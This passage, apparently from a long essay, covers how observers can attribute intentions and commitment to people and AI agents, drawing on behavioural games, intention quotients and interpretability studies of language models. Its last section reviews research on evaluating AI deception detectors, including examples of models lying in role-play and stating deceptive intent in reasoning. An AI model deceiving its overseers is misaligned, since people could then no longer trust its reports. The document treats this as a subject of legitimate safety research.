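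Cheng and colleagues call this a "temporal leap" to a future that the player has already chosen. In the curve they fitted to all the distances, the old dot's advantage equalled about 0.8 of a step. This is weaker evidence of commitment than the drift result, partly because players need a moment to find a dot that has just appeared. That alone might explain the slower start and some of the bias.

### Acting for an imagined observer

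Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, proposed an explanation for the crossroads results, which they had first reported in 2021. In their model, people act as if someone were watching and trying to work out where they are going:

1. At first the player has no commitment and acts on the average of the two restaurants' rewards.
2. She uses Bayesian inverse planning on her own moves to calculate how probable an observer would consider each destination.
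3. When the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, she commits to one restaurant, drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities.
4. From then on she ignores the other restaurant's reward. She also gets a bonus for moves that someone with her destination would make and someone with the other destination wouldn't.

If the walker's random first step were to the left, the left restaurant would become 88 percent probable, so she would commit at once, probably to the left one. She would move at random before committing, much as Chislenko recommends to Buridan's ass.

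The model explains why the preference for the one-restaurant path takes a few steps to develop. Cheng and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.08 and the size of the bonus to match the crossroads data, so the model's close fit to those data (a correlation of 0.98) isn't surprising. A drift that moved the figure back to a point equally far from both restaurants was a better test, because they didn't adjust the model to fit that result. After the drift, the model returned to its first destination 90 percent of the time, compared with 19 of 20 people and 55 percent of the time for a simulation without commitment.

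The researchers also asked 60 people to watch recorded paths and guess the destination. At the eighth step, viewers gave the correct destination an average probability of 0.73 for paths made by people, 0.75 for paths from the commitment model and 0.66 for paths from the simulation without commitment. People's destinations were therefore easier to guess than those of the simulation without commitment, although the players had no audience.

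*Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people committed more strongly in front of others. They committed sooner when someone watched and later when someone played alongside them. The imagined-observer model predicts an effect of this kind, but an ordinary desire to look decisive could also explain it. A reductionist could describe the bonus in step 4 as that desire. But the bonus can't replace the commitment, because it rewards moves that reveal the chosen restaurant, and the player hasn't chosen one until step 3.

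### Filling nets

People also persist too long when they have made progress towards a goal. Eleanor Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied this with a fishing game in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. In each round, the player chooses an offer of crab, octopus or fish to add to a net. A net can hold only one kind, so switching to another empties it, and only a full net earns money. The sizes of the offers change gradually, with occasional large jumps up or down.

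The researchers compared 30 people with a nearly optimal program, which simulates how the offers might develop and picks whichever kind should fill the net soonest, taking into account what a switch would throw away. People followed roughly the same strategy but switched less readily than the program, and this difference grew as the net filled.

The players' attention also shifted towards the animal they were collecting. Between decisions, pictures of the three animals flashed up in random places, and players had to click where each had been. They were faster and more accurate for the animal they were collecting than for the other two. Players with a larger advantage for that animal also tended to be more reluctant to switch (a correlation of 0.50), even though the two measurements came from different sessions.

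Brain scans linked over-persistence to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Activity there tracked the player's progress even between decisions, and players in whom it did so more strongly over-persisted more. Holton and colleagues then had 23 people with damage in various parts of the brain play the game. Only damage to the vmPFC was associated with less over-persistence. The five patients with damage there filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of their age. Five is a small group, but the scans and the patient study identified almost the same area.

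### Collecting suits

In the fishing game, switching destroys progress, so reluctance to switch could come from a strong dislike of losing things. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) used a game without that loss. Players collected tokens from three suits and scored whenever they had seven of one suit. They could switch suits at any time and keep all their tokens. One suit was easier to collect than the others for 30 rounds, and then a different suit became the easy one.

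Suppose a player has five cat tokens and two hat tokens when the easy suit changes from cat to hat. Each try for a cat token now succeeds 20 percent of the time, and each try for a hat token 80 percent of the time. The two missing cat tokens will take about ten rounds (2/0.2) and the five missing hat tokens about six (5/0.8), so she should switch to hats. When the suit closest to completion wasn't the best one to pursue, players still chose it more often than the best one. Telling them how far apart the probabilities were, but not which suit was easy, reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

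Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum, meaning the progress made so far multiplied by the current speed of progress. Just after the change, the player still expects cat tokens to come easily. If speed is the chance of getting a token, cats have a momentum of 5/7 × 0.8, or 0.57, and hats 2/7 × 0.2, or 0.06, so she persists with cats for too long while she learns the new chances. Once she has fully learned them, the momentum is 0.14 for cats and 0.23 for hats, and she switches.

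Another experiment used suits of four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cat tokens and six of eight car tokens needs two more tokens to complete either suit. A planning model that counts missing tokens rates the two suits equally if the chances are equal, but a momentum model rates the car suit higher because it is 75 percent complete and the cat suit is 50 percent complete. The momentum model fitted people's choices better.

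This kind of persistence isn't always a mistake. In simulations where the chances changed gradually, momentum did almost as well as full planning with less calculation. It fell behind only when the chances reversed suddenly, as they did in the experiments with people.

### Language models with nets to fill

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on a text version of the fishing game, 40 times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B are general models. The fifth, Centaur, was trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate people. All five date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

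The table's first column of figures measures persistence as the number of rounds that switching must save before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. An optimal player therefore scores 0.

| Player | Rounds a switch must save | Nets filled | Picked the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 | 94% |
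| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.7 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it hardly ever switched, abandoning its first choice just once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. Gemini was the only one of the five that didn't differ reliably from people on any of the three measures, but Molinaro and colleagues point out that Holton's data were public, so Gemini may have been trained on them.

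Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persistent player, but its persistence looks more like repeating an earlier answer than commitment to a goal. In the researchers' main experiment, a game about brewing potions, it chose the same potion as in the previous round 93 percent of the time. Someone who intends to brew a potion should look for a way to do it, yet Claude used the right ingredients only 7 percent of the time and rarely worked through the possible recipes in order. The newer GPT-5.4 also tended to repeat itself, choosing the same potion 84 percent of the time and succeeding 27 percent of the time, but it played only the potion game.

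### Switching costs, momentum and saved effort

A simpler explanation of the drift result is that people find changing course unpleasant or tiring. If changing destination bothers a player as much as walking three extra steps, the player will go back even when the other restaurant is two steps nearer. The belief-desire account would then need to add only an ordinary aversion to changing course.

A switching cost doesn't explain the crossroads, because neither path there requires the player to change her mind. It also doesn't explain why players who had left their most advanced suit often came back to it, since coming back is another switch. Aenugu and O'Doherty included a switching cost and a tendency to repeat past choices in every model they compared, and the momentum model still fitted best.

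Momentum explains the suits well but not the drift. The drift left the player nearer to the other restaurant, so both her position and her latest movement favoured that one. Momentum could explain her going back only if the effort she had spent still counted as progress after the drift had undone it. Momentum also gives no reason to prefer one of two equally short paths.

People may also persist to avoid planning again. Cheng and colleagues think this probably explains part of their results, and that the path to one restaurant may be attractive because it ends the comparison between the two. But then it should be most attractive at the start, when most of the comparing lies ahead, yet players who started at the crossroads tended to avoid it. A grid without walls also requires very little planning. In a study by Chu and Schulz, which Cheng and colleagues cite, adults and young children first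 chose whether to help a hungry kitten or a lost one. They tended to stick to their choice even when helping that kitten turned out to cost more, although the task required almost no thought.

Persistence may take effort. A study that Cheng and colleagues describe found adult-like commitment in six-year-olds but not five-year-olds, and this commitment was related to how well each child could control their own thoughts and actions.

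Two of these explanations also presuppose something like a commitment. A penalty for changing destination applies only to someone who already has a destination, so the model has to record the current one. Every model that Aenugu and O'Doherty compared has a variable for the current goal, and in each round the simulated player first decides whether to keep that goal. Similarly, an agent can save the effort of planning again only if it stores its existing plan. Bratman says that one purpose of intentions is to save deliberation, so evidence that persistence saves effort supports his theory as much as it challenges it.

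No single rival explanation accounts for all the results, but a reductionist could combine them. A dislike of turning round could explain the drift, momentum could explain the result with the suits, and a wish to look decisive could explain the result at the crossroads.

### Rewards for whole histories

A reductionist can find desires that fit any behaviour. In a simple special case of Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. The formula applies to any Markov decision process, and a modeller can choose what counts as a state. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that any agent that chooses and then pursues its own goals can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with a larger state.

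The largest state a modeller could need is the whole history *h*, meaning every stone the walker has stood on and every step she has taken. The next history is the present one with a step and a stone added, so its probability depends only on the present history and her action, as the model requires. With λ = 1, the special case becomes

r(*h*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*h*)

The table applies this to the committed walker from the start of this section, who may have picked either restaurant. Both histories end on stone 1.

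| How she got to stone 1 | Chance of stepping left | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps left, then the crowd carried her three stones right | 0.87 | −0.14 | −2.02 |
| Two steps right, then the crowd carried her one stone left | 0.13 | −2.02 | −0.14 |

A second walker could have these rewards, and similar ones for every other history, without ever settling on anything. In each history, the exponentials of her rewards add up to 1, so every history is worth log 1, or 0, to her. No step improves her future, and she takes each step exactly as often as the committed walker would. She too goes back after the crowd has moved her.

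The same construction works for the players at the crossroads, the collectors of suits, and any other rule that gives every available action some probability. An action the agent never took would need a reward of minus infinity, but an action it took once in a million times would need only a finite one. So if desires can be about whole histories, no behaviour that follows such a rule could show that an agent has more than beliefs and desires.

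Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is "a distinctive mental state beyond desire". Their experiments rule out agents whose rewards depend only on where they are and what they do next, the kind of agent that most research on inferring goals assumes. They can't rule out agents whose rewards depend on their history, though such rewards are strange desires. The second walker finds a step to the left less unpleasant when her earlier steps were to the left, but she doesn't want lunch any more than she wants anything else.

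### What favours a separate state

A commitment gives a shorter description of the walker's behaviour, which is one reason to prefer it. Over ten undisturbed steps, she could have 1,023 different histories (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 512), and a description based on rewards needs a separate probability for each. A description based on commitment needs only β and the chance that she picks the left restaurant, plus perhaps a chance that she changes her mind.

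Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity complicates this, because they measure a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program could also produce all the rewards for histories. It would calculate from her steps which restaurant she has probably settled on, use that to calculate the chance of each next step, and take the logarithm of that chance. This program is barely longer than the commitment model, but only because it contains that model. It would be much longer without the calculation of what she has settled on.

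Gershman similarly argues that an agent that has fixed its goal can plan within the small set of states that matter for that goal, without keeping every possible goal in view. But he adds that it may keep pursuing a goal that has become a bad one, as people did in these experiments.

Attributing a commitment also lets an observer predict behaviour in situations he hasn't seen. Suppose he has learned the rewards for histories from a thousand undisturbed lunchtimes. None of those histories includes a crowd, so he has no reward for stone 1 after a push and can't predict what the walker will do there. If he thinks she settles on a restaurant and keeps to it, he can predict that she will go back. The imagined-observer model passed a test of this kind when its settings for the crossroads also predicted people's return after a drift.

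Switching costs and momentum are also compact and predict behaviour in new situations. An observer could distinguish them from a commitment by varying the reason for giving up. Cohen and Levesque's walker abandons the left restaurant if it has closed, but not because the right one is giving away desserts. With a fixed switching cost, bad news about the left restaurant and good news about the right one should be equally likely to make her switch if they change the comparison by the same amount.

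The fishing game comes close to this test, because a player may have reason to switch either when offers of her current catch drop sharply or when another kind becomes plentiful. Holton and colleagues call these frustration and temptation, and measured both by their effect on how soon the net would be full. As the net filled, both influenced switching less, but temptation lost more of its influence than frustration. This fits a commitment better than a fixed penalty for switching, although people still sometimes left for a better offer, which Cohen and Levesque's definition rules out. Momentum might produce a similar pattern, since it multiplies the current goal's speed by the progress made so far. Unlike the drift, the fishing game therefore can't separate momentum from commitment.

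## What do self-reports, interventions and internal evidence add?

An observer who only watches people play the fishing game has to guess what they believe and want, but he could also ask them. If a player is a computer program, he can run it in situations he designs or examine its internal states.

### Asking how likely it is

The choices of the woman with the umbrella revealed only the product of a probability and a benefit. If the observer asks her how likely she thinks rain is, he can divide that product by her answer to find out how much she values staying dry.

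Charles Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that economists should routinely ask people what they expect. Economists had traditionally distrusted what people say, so they relied on people's choices and had to make assumptions about their expectations. Manski reviewed surveys that asked people for probabilities, such as their chance of losing their job, and concluded that most people can give useful answers. The answers are rough, since people tend to round them, and some who say "50 percent" may only mean that they have no idea.

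Asking for a yes or no gives much less information than asking for a probability. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1990), Manski considered a best case in which people say they intend to do something whenever they correctly judge that their probability of doing it is at least 0.5. Suppose 60 percent of a town say they intend to buy a car. Each of them could have a probability of buying one anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and each of the others could have a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The share who buy a car could then be as low as 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5) or as high as 80 percent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5).

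This best case treats a stated intention as a prediction. But the forgetful cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore and thinks he probably won't. An observer should therefore ask him both what he has decided and how likely he is to do it. If he answers "to stop" and "40 percent", the observer couldn't have inferred the first answer from the second. He could still be wrong about himself, as Anna Karenina may be when she says she is leaving her lover.

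### Changing what people intend

People who say they intend to exercise do exercise more than others, but this may be because they enjoy it more. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore combined 47 experimental tests of treatments that had strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the control group and did more of the behaviour than about 64 percent.

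Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a weaker effect when they combined experiments on physical activity. Intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and activity by only 0.15.

These experiments suggest that stated intentions influence what people do, but they don't show that an intention is a state separate from belief and desire. A leaflet that persuades someone to exercise probably also changes what she believes about exercise and how much she wants to do it. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) is more relevant because it combined 94 tests of a treatment aimed at plans. People who already had a goal decided when, where and how they would act on it, for example "if it is Monday at six, I will go to the pool". This raised their success by 0.65 standard deviations. That result is harder to explain by a stronger desire, although making a plan also gives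 people a new belief about when they will act.

### How close to the best possible policy?

With a program, an observer can calculate what it would do in any situation he can model. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use this to assess whether a self-driving car hit a pedestrian intentionally. They compare three probabilities of a collision from the same starting point:

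1. The highest probability that any allowed driving policy could produce.
2. The lowest probability that any allowed policy could produce.
3. The probability that the car's own policy produces.

The *intention quotient* shows where the third probability falls between the other two:

(own − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose the policy most likely to hit the pedestrian would do so 90 percent of the time, the most careful policy 10 percent and the car's own policy 74 percent. The quotient is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.8. The denominator, also 0.8 here, is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much the car's choices could affect the outcome. For a sequence of events, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to moments when the scope was larger.

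Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated collision on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the car's view. They counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, and had decided beforehand to require a scope of agency of at least 0.5. The first driver's quotient was 0.73, and its scope of agency was only 0.18, because no driver could have done much on that road to cause or prevent the collision. The researchers therefore generated similar collisions with a drier road, a clearer view or a more careless pedestrian, and recalculated the averages.

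| Driver | Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The results match how the researchers designed the drivers. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) adds that a fuller test would compare the quotients with people's judgements about whether a driver acted intentionally.

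### The walkers again

The quotient also shows what a disturbance adds in the case of the two walkers. One has settled on the left restaurant and the other heads for whichever restaurant is nearer, both with β set to 1. If a walker's steps always land where she aims them, she can guarantee that she reaches the left restaurant or that she avoids it. The highest and lowest probabilities of reaching it are therefore 1 and 0, and the quotient equals her chance of reaching it before the other restaurant.

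On stone −2, the quotient is almost exactly 1 for the committed walker and 0.99 for the uncommitted one. After the crowd has carried them both to stone 1, the committed walker's quotient is still almost 1, but the uncommitted walker's is 0.07. To end up on the left, the uncommitted walker has to stray back to the midpoint before she reaches the right door. The probability of that is about 0.14, and from the midpoint she is equally likely to finish at either restaurant.

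This calculation depends on knowing what the committed walker has stored in memory. The basic method assumes a policy that responds only to the present state, so an earlier decision can have no effect. Cano Córdoba extends the method to policies with a limited memory, but it needs more computation as the memory gets larger.

Cano Córdoba also uses the quotient to define commitment over time. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some moment on, its quotient stays above a chosen threshold. The agent may relax once the outcome is almost certain or give up once it is almost impossible. This definition resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, except that the probabilities come from the observer's model of the world rather than the agent's beliefs. A walker who turns back because she wrongly thinks the restaurant on the left has closed would therefore count as uncommitted.

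### Aims, side effects and mistakes

A high quotient doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the outcome. Bratman's Strategic Bomber has a quotient near 1 for the deaths of the children next door to his target, though he isn't aiming to kill them.

If the bomber were a program, an observer could run it and see whether it still bombs the plant when the deaths are impossible, as in the evacuated school, or inevitable, as in the causal definitions of intention. Either test works only if the program can detect the change, because without information that the school is empty, it will act as if the school were full.

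A mistaken belief can also produce a high quotient. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 as 80 on speed-limit signs and so accelerates to 80 wherever the limit is 30. By this method, the car shows evidence of speeding intentionally in slow areas, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that the result is still useful for deciding who is accountable, because other road users face the same danger either way. To find out the car's aim, someone could change the sign to 50. If the car then drives at 50, it is following the signs, and the earlier speeding came from a false belief.

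These tests help distinguish policies that look alike in ordinary conditions, but not descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every possible condition, such as the rival accounts of the woman with the umbrella that follow from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

### Intentions from a record of behaviour

Often an observer has only recordings. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional policy graphs*, describe a method that needs no access to the program at all. It works like this:

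1. A person chooses a simple vocabulary for describing situations, such as "holding soup" or "next to the serving hatch".
2. From the recordings, the method estimates how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what happens next.
3. The person proposes desires the agent might have. Each is an action in a certain kind of situation, such as handing over soup at the hatch.
4. For every situation, the method adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead from it to fulfilling the desire. The total is the strength of the agent's intention.
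5. The person sets a *commitment threshold*, and the method attributes an intention only when its strength reaches that threshold.

In the cooking game Overcooked, one agent stood holding a dish beside a finished pot of soup. The graph gave the agent a 0.82 probability of delivering the soup, so the method would attribute an intention to deliver it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more likely to succeed, but leaves more behaviour unexplained. In another kitchen, an agent of the same type never got into a position to fulfil any of the three desires the researchers proposed, so the method couldn't explain its behaviour.

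The strength of an intention in this method is a forecast, which can be high for reasons unrelated to commitment. Suppose a driver on a one-way street has a 0.96 probability of passing a certain shop. Under the policy graph method, the driver would count as intending to pass it at any threshold up to 0.96. If the best policy for passing the shop would succeed with probability 0.98 and the worst with probability 0.95, the intention quotient is only 0.33, and the scope of agency is 0.03.

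The uncommitted walker at the midpoint has a 0.5 probability of ending at each restaurant. Because the method tests each desire separately, a threshold of 0.5 would assign her two intentions that she can't carry out together. It is more natural to say she hasn't decided yet.

The graph also can't predict the result of an action the agent never took. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that predicting this would require intervening in the environment. The graph also can't predict the result of a push that never occurred in the recordings.

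### Finding and changing a plan

An observer cannot distinguish a committed walker from one who has rewards for whole histories by intervening from outside. But if the observer could find a destination stored inside one of the walkers, change it from left to right, and see her turn round, he would know that the stored destination was guiding her steps.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Simple decoders could predict from the network's internal state which squares it would cross and where it would push the boxes. When the researchers wrote a different plan into that state, the network usually carried it out.

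Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that they found plans in a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, its internal state represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted one for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

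These edits show that something inside the network represents a future action and affects the steps towards it, which is part of what Bratman says intentions do. He also says intentions tend to persist. To test that, an observer would have to offer the network a slightly better option after it formed its plan, and check whether the stored plan made it less likely to switch.

### Maps and plans in a language model

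Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with decoding. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from 2025, as it navigated grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid, and the prompt specified its goal square.

The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no reliable difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from descriptions of games that keys lead to progress. Its behaviour alone doesn't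 show whether it wanted the key or wrongly believed it would need the key.

They trained a decoder to read the content of each square from the model's internal states, to find out what the model believed about the grid. The decoder was right about 70 percent of the time, and it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58 percent of the model's mistakes would have been optimal moves if the decoded grid had been correct. This suggests that many mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these moves would be optimal on the decoded grid by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

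Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its internal states. It got the next move right 66 percent of the time after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 42 percent before the reasoning and 25 percent by guessing. But it was better at predicting the next five moves from the states before the reasoning, getting all five right 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent by guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal states from the longer route towards the immediate step.

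This kind of decoder learns from the moves the model made, so it finds whatever predicts them. That could be a plan, or a set of habits that leads to the same moves.

Editing was less successful than in the Sokoban network. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal state with states from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they edited all its layers at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Editing single layers at the places where the decoders had worked had no effect, so the information the decoders found there may not be what the model uses to choose its moves.

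### Who labels the examples?

The decoder was trained to predict the true contents of the grid squares, not the model's beliefs about them. When it puts the goal in the wrong place, either the model has a false belief or the decoder has misread it. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one. Accurate maps of the model's beliefs should predict its moves at least as well as the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues think part of the problem is having to choose one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely squares, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but this also gives a move more ways to count as optimal.

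Labels are a bigger problem when nobody knows what the model is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception by models, because that label depends on what the model believes and wants. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does, but is often unsure what a language model wants or believes.

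In one example, a prompt tells Gemini 2.5 Pro that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. The model says that the documents are safe. This would count as a lie under a well-known test of honesty, but the model also describes its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story, so it may not intend to mislead anyone.

Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they gave it characters from the honesty test and then told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself correctly. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. If so, an observer who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training a lie detector on an honest answer.

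A model's written reasoning can serve as a kind of self-report. When a 2025 model openly states in its reasoning that it means to deceive, Smith and colleagues consider that statement a sound basis for labelling it deceptive. But an observer who relies on written reasoning will label every unstated deception as honest, and a detector trained on those labels may learn to recognise only stated deception. Training a model to hold a chosen belief doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to check whether the training worked.

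Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict the system's behaviour. On this view, there may be no fact about which of two equally predictive descriptions is correct. That is less worrying for someone who only wants predictions, but it would leave a decoder with no single right answer to learn.

To train a decoder for commitments, researchers would need examples of agents that have settled on something and agents that merely favour it, labelled correctly even when the two behave alike. Belief-desire-intention agents could supply these examples because, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out, their designers write the intentions into the program, where anyone can read them. But a decoder trained on those agents might fail on a network that had learned to plan by itself, and researchers don't have the correct labels for such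 a network that they would need to check.
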